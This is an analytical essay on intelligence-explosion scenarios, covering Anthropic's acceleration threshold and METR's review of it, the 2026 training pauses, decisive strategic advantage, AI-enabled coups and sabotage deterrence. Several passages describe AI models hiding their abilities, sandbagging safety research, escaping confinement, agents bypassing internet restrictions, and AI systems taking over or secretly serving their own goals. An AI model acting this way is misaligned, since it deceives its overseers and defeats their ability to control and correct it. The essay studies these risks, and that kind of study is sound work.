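The seed AI project hardly needed to keep secrets. The Singularity Institute published online its plans to build a superintelligence, and few people took notice. Governments had no reason to watch a small non-profit, and a program on a cluster of ordinary computers would not have shown up in chip sales or electricity demand. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that if the takeoff lasted only minutes or days, people would have very little chance to deliberate, and the outcome might be settled before anyone noticed anything unusual.

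Bostrom also gave the best-known account of an AI that hides from its makers. In his takeover scenario, a seed AI that has rapidly improved itself enters what he called the covert preparation phase, in which it plans how to achieve its long-term goals. The plan may include concealing its progress and pretending to be cooperative and docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it may persuade them to give it an internet connection, or hack its way out. It acts openly only when it is strong enough not to need secrecy.

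An AI would have a reason to pretend to cooperate whenever its goals differed from its makers' and they could still switch it off or change it. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of good goals. OpenBrain has this problem when it tests Agent-3. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such an AI stops cooperating.

*AI 2027* describes a secretive company as well as a deceptive AI. In January 2027, only the team working on Agent-2, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and the Chinese spies inside the company know what the model can really do. China steals it in February. OpenBrain's secrecy thus keeps the public uninformed but fails against China, the rival it most needs to keep out. The public learns of the worries about Agent-4 in October, from a leaked memo.

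The signs that Agent-4 is deceptive are indirect. When researchers examine its internal activity, they find that copies of it often think about deception and AI takeover. Its work on some safety research also improves when they add random noise to its calculations, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. The evidence is alarming but not conclusive, and in the "race" ending the people in charge narrowly decide to keep using Agent-4.

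Hiding its abilities is harder for Agent-4 than for Bostrom's AI. A program that edits its own code might improve without anyone noticing, but a company that trains successors has to assign chips to each training run and measure the result. A model could hide its skill at AI research only by doing the research badly, which would slow the takeoff for as long as it did so. It could more easily hide its goals or do badly only at selected tasks, as Agent-4 does.

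### Why a company might keep its best models

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether companies would release models that could do AI research. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed, 11 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

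Answers were less lopsided on the narrower question of whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the twenty people who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would vary by company. The sample is small and many participants already had an interest in the subject, so their reasons are more useful than the totals.

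The most common reason for keeping a model internal, which came up in 12 interviews, was that releasing it would help competitors. Ten participants pointed out that chips serving customers can't also do research. One of them guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, selling access is a poor use of the chips unless customers pay a great deal for it. Six mentioned security, including the risk that outsiders could distill a released model by training their own models to imitate it.

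Money was also the main argument on the other side. Ten participants thought companies would have to release their models because they depend on revenue and investors. A startup founder said the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and therefore have to show growth. Seven expected the government to step in if a company tried to keep such a system to itself, and one thought the FBI would raid it. Secrecy could also fail because insiders leak the news or because AI companies like to boast.

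A company can satisfy both economic arguments by selling a weaker model and keeping a stronger one. One participant expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and distil it into cheaper models for customers. Field and colleagues therefore suggest that "internal" or "public" may be too simple a choice. So far, this mixed approach describes Anthropic best.

### The models outsiders had not seen

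In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR disclosed several models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR knew only by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October respectively. Rodriguez describes all three as better than any model the public had seen.

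Model 2 had thus been finished for more than three months and was still unreleased. Such a delay isn't unusual. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 and preparing it for release, and METR also found an Anthropic model from 2022 that never came out. But a delay matters more when progress is faster. If Anthropic had really doubled its pace, it now made about as much progress in three months as it used to make in six. Unlike GPT-4 before its release, the unreleased models were also doing much of the work on their successors.

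The unreleased models were also important evidence of the acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observed that the faster progress is visible only if you include them. Outsiders could see that Anthropic was spending enormous sums on chips and staff, but they couldn't reliably tell from the released models that the research had sped up.

A large AI company is therefore much easier to find than an obscure team, but its progress is harder to judge than its fame suggests. Anyone can learn where its data centres are and roughly how much power they use, but outsiders cannot see how well its newest algorithms work. In a software intelligence explosion, nearly all the important changes would be in the algorithms.

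### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and its redactions removed most of METR's best evidence. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on the missing material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

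Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, said the company was withholding what was driving the acceleration because the information was commercially sensitive and because publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check and said that Anthropic was still weighing the decision.

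The second reason is serious. If METR had described a training method that doubled the pace of research, other companies could have copied it, worsening the risk METR was warning about. But both reasons justify removing the same passages, so an outsider can't tell how much the company removed for safety and how much to protect its business.

Critics answer that a warning is much weaker without its evidence. Brinsa complains in an article's subtitle that the public "got the verdict without the evidence". METR itself said that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. The missing material included the reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration, and the analysis of possible bottlenecks, whose omission Mowshowitz particularly regretted. A forecast depends most on these two matters, because there is much less to worry about if hiring caused the speed-up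 or if chips are about to run short.

METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Releasing it might not have settled the argument, but other experts could have interpreted it themselves. Letting a few more outside specialists read the full text in confidence would have answered part of the criticism without giving rivals useful details. Even people close to the assessment lacked the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the result the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. She works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

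The terms of such reviews were still changing. METR's staff had also examined Anthropic's assessment of "misalignment", the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed that review altogether. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge the report's reasoning better than they could judge the models. This is a particular weakness when assessing whether a model hides its aims.

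Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* in August that he had been wrong to be sceptical of Anthropic's periodic reports, because they contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company could have kept to itself. His approval assumed that Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst information without saying so.

### From no warning to published thresholds

In a hard takeoff as Yudkowsky pictured it, a warning would be of little use. If the process takes hours, it would end before a government could hold its first meeting. His 2006 chapter also argued that steady progress might take people by surprise, because they tend to put a village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. The distance between the two is very small compared with the distance from either to a mouse or a chimpanzee.

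Language models gave more notice than that, because companies sold weak versions for years and customers could watch them improve. Some companies also decided in advance which developments should count as a warning. Anthropic does this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a document that links the abilities of its models to the safeguards it plans to have. Cotra summarises the threshold for AI research, in the version that took effect in July 2026, as two conditions:

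1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The cause is plausibly AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The threshold is an early warning, so crossing it doesn't mean the models are already dangerous. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic planned to have taken serious steps by then to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. The policy addresses both forms of secrecy in *AI 2027*, because better security would hinder a rival trying to take the model and better monitoring might catch a model working against the company.

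A threshold for a company's pace of progress has an advantage over a test of a single model, because a model might deliberately do badly on a test, or the test might be too easy to show how capable the model is. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that by August 2026, models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability. A company's pace of progress has no maximum score, but it takes months to measure, and the result depends on the period chosen for comparison.

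### Less than two, or about two

METR had doubted Anthropic's reasoning before the threshold became an issue. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey about how staff used its models. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR considered the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noted that people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate the research before it could fully automate it.

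Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August and covered February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. It still rated the risk from automated research as "low", though with less conviction than in February, according to rud.is.

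METR also read the private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

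METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the larger assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. It also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

The two organisations therefore agreed on almost all the facts. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and both thought the true figure might be above 2. Anthropic relied on its central estimate and told the public that it had not reached 2, while METR also took the uncertainty into account. METR's approach makes more sense for an early warning, which is useful only if it comes before everyone is sure. The policy's wording also supports METR's approach, because the threshold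 covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. A company at 1.97 with better models in training would have needed a good reason to expect the figure to stay below 2.

Anthropic could have made a better argument using the baseline. Its policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped much, and METR had acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If progress in some earlier period was 20 per cent faster, twice the recent rate would be only about 1.67 times the earlier one. Outsiders can't tell whether this matters in practice, because the necessary figures are not public.

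Anthropic soon gave up its position anyway. In early November, in a filing for its planned sale of shares to the public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra used METR's report to argue that Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic agreed in the filing of 10 November. According to Rodriguez, it said only that it was evaluating the implications, without saying what it would do.

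The warning thus worked, but slowly. METR thought that models dated 15 July might have crossed the line, but it did not say so publicly until almost four months after that date. *AI 2027* has overall progress reaching twice the normal pace in January 2027 and the superhuman AI researcher arriving seven months later. On that schedule, a four-month delay would use up more than half the time available for a response. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, which assumes that the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year. That would still give far more notice than a seed AI would have, though the notice would help only if somebody acted on it.

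### The pauses of 2026

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought it unsafe for an AI designer to assume that someone could always shut the AI down. In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies interrupted some of their most advanced work. The table lists the main cases, taken from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) and Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

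| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release | Two weeks; announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments, along with outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks; announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From September, until it was confident in further safeguards |

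These pauses followed incidents in which AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised.

People can still interrupt automated AI research at several points. Training a model takes weeks or months on chips that a company controls, and its managers can stop a run, postpone the next one or refuse to release the result. They have been willing to do so even when it disrupted their plans. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A seed AI that rewrote itself within hours would offer no such opportunities.

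OpenAI's September pause went further than the others because it covered use as well as training. If a company stops training but lets its best models keep working, they can still write code, plan experiments and look for better algorithms, which may improve the next training run. Stopping the models' use of tools interrupts that research. But the statement applied only to OpenAI's most capable models, so older ones could presumably keep working.

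None of these pauses tested whether a company could stop an intelligence explosion. They were temporary and limited to particular kinds of work, and the rest of the industry kept going. Visible incidents prompted the pauses, but an AI in Bostrom's covert preparation phase would avoid causing any. No company had to stop a system that was able and determined to prevent a shutdown.

At a faster pace, a company would also lose more progress each time it paused, so a manager who found it hard to stop in 2026 would find it much harder during a takeoff. A two-week pause at twice the old speed gives up about four weeks of ordinary progress. At 5.5 times the old speed, which OpenBrain reaches in June 2027, it would give up 11 weeks. But the reasons for stopping would also be stronger by then because, as Rodriguez points out, each faster round leaves less time to check a new model before it helps to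 build the next.

Anthropic has been the company most open about its early warning, but crossing a threshold doesn't oblige it to stop either. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

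### Slowing down together

Anthropic preferred a slowdown that included its rivals. Its June essay, *When AI builds itself*, proposed a way for companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown and verify compliance, and said that Anthropic would join if its competitors verifiably did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He said that recent advances were driven mainly by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

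Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). The other two steps depended on agreements that did not yet exist.

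The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call to slow down, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, opposed it. The companies' support didn't lead to an immediate slowdown. METR was inside Anthropic when Amodei's essay appeared, and the company finished training Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic broke no promise, since it had never offered to slow down alone, but the timing shows that a call for collective restraint changes little while each company waits for the others.

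On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its main parts as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures might help an outsider find out what a company is doing, or help a board notice a problem. None of them limits how fast a company may improve its models, and the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

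A rule against self-improvement would need careful wording. Field and colleagues quote a consensus statement from a meeting in Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". This would clearly forbid a seed AI from rewriting itself unsupervised, but a company whose employees approve every training run could comply while AI did nearly all the research and the pace of research kept rising. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether such "red lines" were a good idea, though almost all of them favoured measures to make AI development more transparent.

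A company has little reason to stop if it can't tell whether its rivals have stopped. From outside, a data centre that is serving customers looks much like one that is running experiments. Better algorithms leave even fewer traces, and a company may keep its newest models internal for months. Evaluators with access to internal records could at least confirm that a large training run had stopped. They would have more trouble enforcing a limit on the pace of research, since even METR's team, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's data, could only estimate the speed-up within a wide range.

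## Decisive advantage: whether a lead becomes control

A company that won't slow down alone usually worries about what a rival would do with a lead. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the most extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technology and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014), who summarised his chapter on the subject for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*, explains that Bostrom also asked whether a project with such an advantage would use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. A singleton could be a government, a small group of people or an AI.

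World domination is a high standard, and how hard it is to reach depends on the opposition. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to achieve it in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Destroying much of the world may be far easier than ruling it, so an AI or a state could cause a catastrophe without having a decisive advantage.

The argument that the first project to take off will end up in control has four premises:

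1. The leader's takeoff outruns its rivals'.
2. Its methods don't leak to them in time.
3. Superior intelligence turns into physical and political power.
4. Nobody prevents the leader from using that power.

In the seed AI scenario, the argument that a lead becomes control rests almost entirely on speed. A takeoff that lasts hours leaves rivals no time to catch up, spies no time to steal the program, and governments no time to react. If the takeoff lasts months, each of these premises needs separate support.

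Besides the speed of takeoff, Bostrom considered how quickly ideas spread, whether a government might regulate or seize the project, and how easy it is to stay ahead. In the historical cases he looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A takeoff lasting days would be over before a rival that far behind had started its own, while a takeoff lasting years would probably involve several projects at once.

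### How a four-month lead grows

Bostrom also argued that a rival could begin its own takeoff before the leader's had finished and still end up far behind. Suppose a leader is four months ahead, automates its research and starts moving at ten times the normal pace. In half a year it makes 60 months of normal progress. A rival at the normal pace makes 6, so the lead grows by 54 months, to 58. For comparison, 58 months before October 2026 was December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out.

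The rival might instead reach the same point four months later and speed up in the same way. The table gives the leader's lead in both cases, in months of normal progress.

| Months since the leader sped up | Rival stays at the normal pace | Rival speeds up four months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 58 | 40 |
| 12 | 112 | 40 |

In the last column, the rival is always four months behind by the calendar. But the leader now makes 40 months of normal progress in that time, so the capability gap is ten times as large as at the start.

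The gap settles at 40 only because the pace stays at ten. In the earlier example, with r at 1.5 and a first doubling of four months, the leader's software is twice as good as that of a rival four months behind when the leader completes its first doubling, and about 29 times as good when it completes its tenth. With r at 0.7, the leader's advantage shrinks to only about 1.2 times by the fifth doubling. A short lead can therefore become overwhelming in an explosion but would gradually lose its value in a fizzle.

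The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic has a much smaller effect. In half a year at that pace, a four-month lead would grow to ten months against a rival that didn't speed up, and to eight months against one that later doubled its pace too.

### How long leads have lasted

Leads have been short since early 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

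These times are for individual models, so a company can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own best model. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, outscored GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier. Some leads were too small to measure reliably. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0, but both scores have an uncertainty range of about 158 to 170.

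Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months, or 8 points on the index. It also found that American developers had built every leading model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

These figures make it unlikely that one company would be alone in a takeoff lasting a year or more. But they cover only models that outsiders could test, and automated research would change the conditions that produced these leads. So far, a slightly better model has made a company's researchers only slightly more productive, and rivals could buy access to the model for their own work. If models did most of the research, the company with the best model would progress fastest and have a strong reason to keep the model internal. Ideas also spread when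 employees change jobs, which automated researchers wouldn't do.

Rivals have a better chance of keeping up until AI does most of the work of improving AI. Grace notes that before Bostrom's crossover, most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is also improving quickly. METR's comparison is consistent with this, since Anthropic's speed-up looked smaller against other developers' models than against its own past.

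### What a thief would get

A seed AI would have been unusually easy to copy, because its source code contained nearly everything that mattered and it needed only ordinary computers. A participant in the discussion of Grace's summary pointed out that a country secretly defecting from a joint nuclear project has to build reactors and obtain nuclear material, while a defector from an AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives. In the early texts, the safeguards against such theft were obscurity and speed.

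A rival might want a modern AI company's model weights, the methods that produced them, and its chips. A thief can copy the weights and methods but can't easily steal the chips in a data centre. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, calls security at most AI companies "remarkably lax" and says that well-resourced countries can get at their information.

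A stolen model goes out of date quickly in a takeoff. If the leader moves at ten times the normal pace, a copy from three months ago is behind by two and a half years of normal progress. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 in February, and OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March. But a stolen model can do research, so it may let the thief speed up. In the table above, that would move the thief from the middle column to the last one, and the lag would be shorter than four months if the theft was recent.

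The thief would still need chips. The participant who mentioned the thumb drives also asked why a rival that could see the leader's code couldn't simply run it. One reply was that the rival might take time to accept that its own approach was losing. Another was that the code might require different hardware, which is a much larger problem now that a leading project runs on hundreds of thousands of chips. Forethought expects whoever has the most chips and the best starting algorithms to get furthest in a software intelligence explosion. So leaked methods would help the best-equipped rival most, and would help a small group very little.

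### From intelligence to power

Bostrom thought that humans dominate other animals because of a slightly larger set of mental abilities, and that a further increase might bring a similar gain in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed this, according to the reading group's *Superintelligence 8*. He has some support from history, since humans had roughly their present brains for well over 100,000 years before they began farming. Their power must therefore also have come from their numbers and accumulated knowledge. But automated researchers would start with much of that knowledge, and there could be millions of them.

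In a guest contribution to Grace's post, Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would give it the output of a $10 trillion budget. Leading projects have become much richer since 2014, and one that spends $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold increase to reach the same output. Another participant argued that outproducing the whole economy was too strict a standard, because a project could aim for control of the main armies instead.

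The seed AI scenario avoided this problem by relying on molecular manufacturing, which would let an AI turn designs into machines almost immediately. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an essay in which two Epoch AI researchers, JS Denain and Anson Ho, criticise people who predict nanotechnology and similar advances for often relying only on AI becoming more capable, without seriously analysing how hard the technology is to build. A superintelligence might find a fast way to build it, but even a very good design can still need slow experiments and equipment that doesn't exist yet. Newer accounts mostly depend on less exotic methods.

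**Cyber operations** need no new factories. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure as one possible source of "subnuclear dominance", the power to subdue opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence. They argue that attackers have the advantage because power and water systems often run on software that is years out of date.

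But a lead in hacking can also help defenders. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview's abilities to the public, its partners used the model to find and fix weaknesses in software. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the pre-Mythos monthly record. Once a weakness is fixed, later attackers can't use it. Defenders benefited because Anthropic chose to share its lead, which a project seeking domination would not do. Even a successful attack might only cause chaos, since disabling a country's power grid is much easier than governing the country.

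**Military research** could take a leader further. Hendrycks and colleagues use "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy. They suggest that AI might locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence good enough to prevent retaliation, but they don't show that any of this would work. They also mention the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American attempt to build such a defence during the Cold War, which failed despite heavy spending. A leader would need to be extremely confident in its new weapons, because a few surviving missiles could destroy its cities. Building and testing the weapons would take time and might alert rivals.

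**Industrial growth** is a plausible way to turn a lead into power, and it requires no single breakthrough. A country whose robots build more robots could eventually outproduce all its rivals. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 as production grows. But new factories take years to build and rivals can see them, so everyone else would have more time to respond.

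An AI or its owners could also gain power through other people. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. In the discussion of Grace's post, some participants used the Spanish conquests as an example of decisive advantage, while others answered that disease and local allies explained much of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo, later a main author of *AI 2027*, replied that an AI could use allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advises one side and ends up in charge.

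### Who would hold the advantage

A very capable AI doesn't automatically give anyone control of the world. Grace points out that the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than humanity without acting as a single strategic force, because they might work for different owners. She also distinguishes the people who build an AI from those who decide what it does. In the seed AI scenario, the AI itself would hold power after takeoff, whatever its programmers had intended, while in the modern scenario there are more candidates for who would hold it.

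The two endings of *AI 2027* give the advantage to different parties. In the "race" ending, Agent-5 wins the trust of the American government, which gives it more and more authority. Agent-5 then reaches an understanding with its Chinese counterpart, and the AIs kill nearly everyone once robots can do the work. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with safer models, and a small committee of government officials and company leaders controls them. Both endings require less of the AI than Yudkowsky's scenario, because people build the factories and weapons and hand over control of them.

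Company leaders or politicians might also use AI to seize power for themselves. Forethought starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. AI could remove that check in three ways:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. This could begin with an oversight, such as training military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without saying which takes priority.
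- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI and orders it to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation does the same to its successor, until the military buys robots that pass every test and later take part in a coup.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into the armed forces' systems.

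A group much smaller than a country could seize power this way. In the same discussion, Grace accepted that the United States could perhaps have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, but thought a small group of the people involved would have struggled to take that power for themselves. That obstacle would disappear if soldiers and officials could no longer refuse to cooperate. Forethought adds that a coup in the leading AI country might then give its leaders control over the rest of the world.

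Only exclusive access depends on one project being well ahead. A president could use loyal AI to stage a coup even if several companies sold equally good models, so a balance between companies offers only partial protection. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that developers share their best systems with several independent parties. Sharing the systems would make power less concentrated, but it would also increase the number of places they could be stolen from.

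Someone with a decisive advantage might also decline to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't try to conquer the world. One participant in the discussion of Grace's summary used Bostrom's point about risk to explain why an AI might act differently. A government with an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably not take the gamble, but an AI that cared only about the average result might. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage to form a singleton.

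### Rivals who would not wait

In the seed AI argument, other countries find out about the project too late to do anything, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to find out early and attack it. A country that believed its rival was about to gain total dominance would sabotage the rival's AI, perhaps by secretly interfering with training runs at first and later by attacking data centres. Each side would know this, so neither should try for a monopoly. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

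Modern AI projects are good targets for sabotage, unlike a seed AI, which would have been very hard to find or bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja note that leading data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Preventive attacks also have precedents. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

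Peter Wildeford, one of the critics, wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney questioned whether either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one. The arithmetic of the four-month lead supports them, provided that progress does become so fast. The critics also doubted that countries could retaliate reliably or identify an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that sabotage requires neither, because it works by stopping a project beforehand.

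Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and colleagues argued that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by letting a rival sabotage it, so the threat of sabotage might not make it stop. Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that some countries might carry on regardless, but thought the threat would still slow them down, because they would have to spend money on protecting their data centres, and might persuade them to choose less dangerous methods.

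Timing is a more serious difficulty. The key assumption, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, is that there is a level of AI progress that others can detect and at which they can still intervene in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals may not be able to see enough for this to work. METR had difficulty measuring Anthropic's pace from the inside, which supports this objection because a foreign intelligence service would probably know less.

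Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully autonomous AI research as a point at which sabotage would clearly be justified. They expect a takeoff from there to last months or years, long enough for others to respond. But research could become very fast before it is fully autonomous. OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress at ten times the normal pace when losing its remaining human staff would still halve its speed. A rival that waited for full autonomy would lose much of its time to respond.

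A country that acted earlier would have weaker evidence and might attack a project that posed no threat. Rehman and colleagues raised this danger, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the race to superintelligence creates it whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. They want countries to agree on inspections and explain in advance how they would respond, which should reduce mistakes. But a government that had publicly promised to attack might find it harder to hold back when the evidence was unclear.

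Foreign sabotage also offers little protection against a domestic coup. By the time other countries recognised that a few people had taken over the leading AI power, those people might already control its military.

### Several powers in balance

Christiano thought the result was more likely to be several powers than one. New technologies usually spread through the world, or at least through a country or a wartime alliance. A small group with better technology does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its lead is large enough to make up for its small size. It also usually earns more by selling the technology than by keeping it to itself. In a war, each side has reason to share technology with its allies, until at most a handful of factions remain.

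By late 2026, the evidence mostly fitted this view. Leads among released models were short, the leading companies depended on customers and suppliers, and several countries had nuclear weapons that AI had not made obsolete. How long the balance would last depends partly on what drives the explosion. The table gives Forethought's expectations.

| Type of explosion | Who controls it | Countries most involved | Concentration of power |
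|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms | United States | Potentially very high; perhaps one country or company |
| AI-technology | The same owners, with influence for chip suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Lower |
| Full-stack | Owners of AI, chip suppliers and much of heavy industry | Many, including China and the Gulf states | Lowest |

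A software explosion is the greatest threat to a balance of power, because the leader can use the chips it already has. Suppliers could refuse to sell it more, but that would have little effect if the explosion took only a few months. In the other two types, the leader needs new chips or new factories, so suppliers have a chance to bargain and rivals have time to catch up. Countries with strong industries and permissive rules might overtake it.

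Forethought also considers it fairly plausible that a software explosion would slow after improving software about a thousandfold, and that growth from better and more numerous chips would start slowly some time later. In the interval, the leader would have a large software advantage but would still depend on physical industry to expand. Whether it could gain control during that time would depend mostly on how much damage it could do by hacking and how much of the economy it could run with existing machines.

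A balance of power might not make the world much safer, because each power in the race could risk losing control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept only a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that a government afraid of losing an AI race might accept a chance of more than 10 per cent of losing control of its AI.

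Governments could also lose control of AI while their countries remained evenly matched. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate with each other, and the Chinese AI serves its own goals at its government's expense. Each government needs an AI's help to understand the other AI's offers, so it cannot reliably tell whether its own negotiator is loyal.
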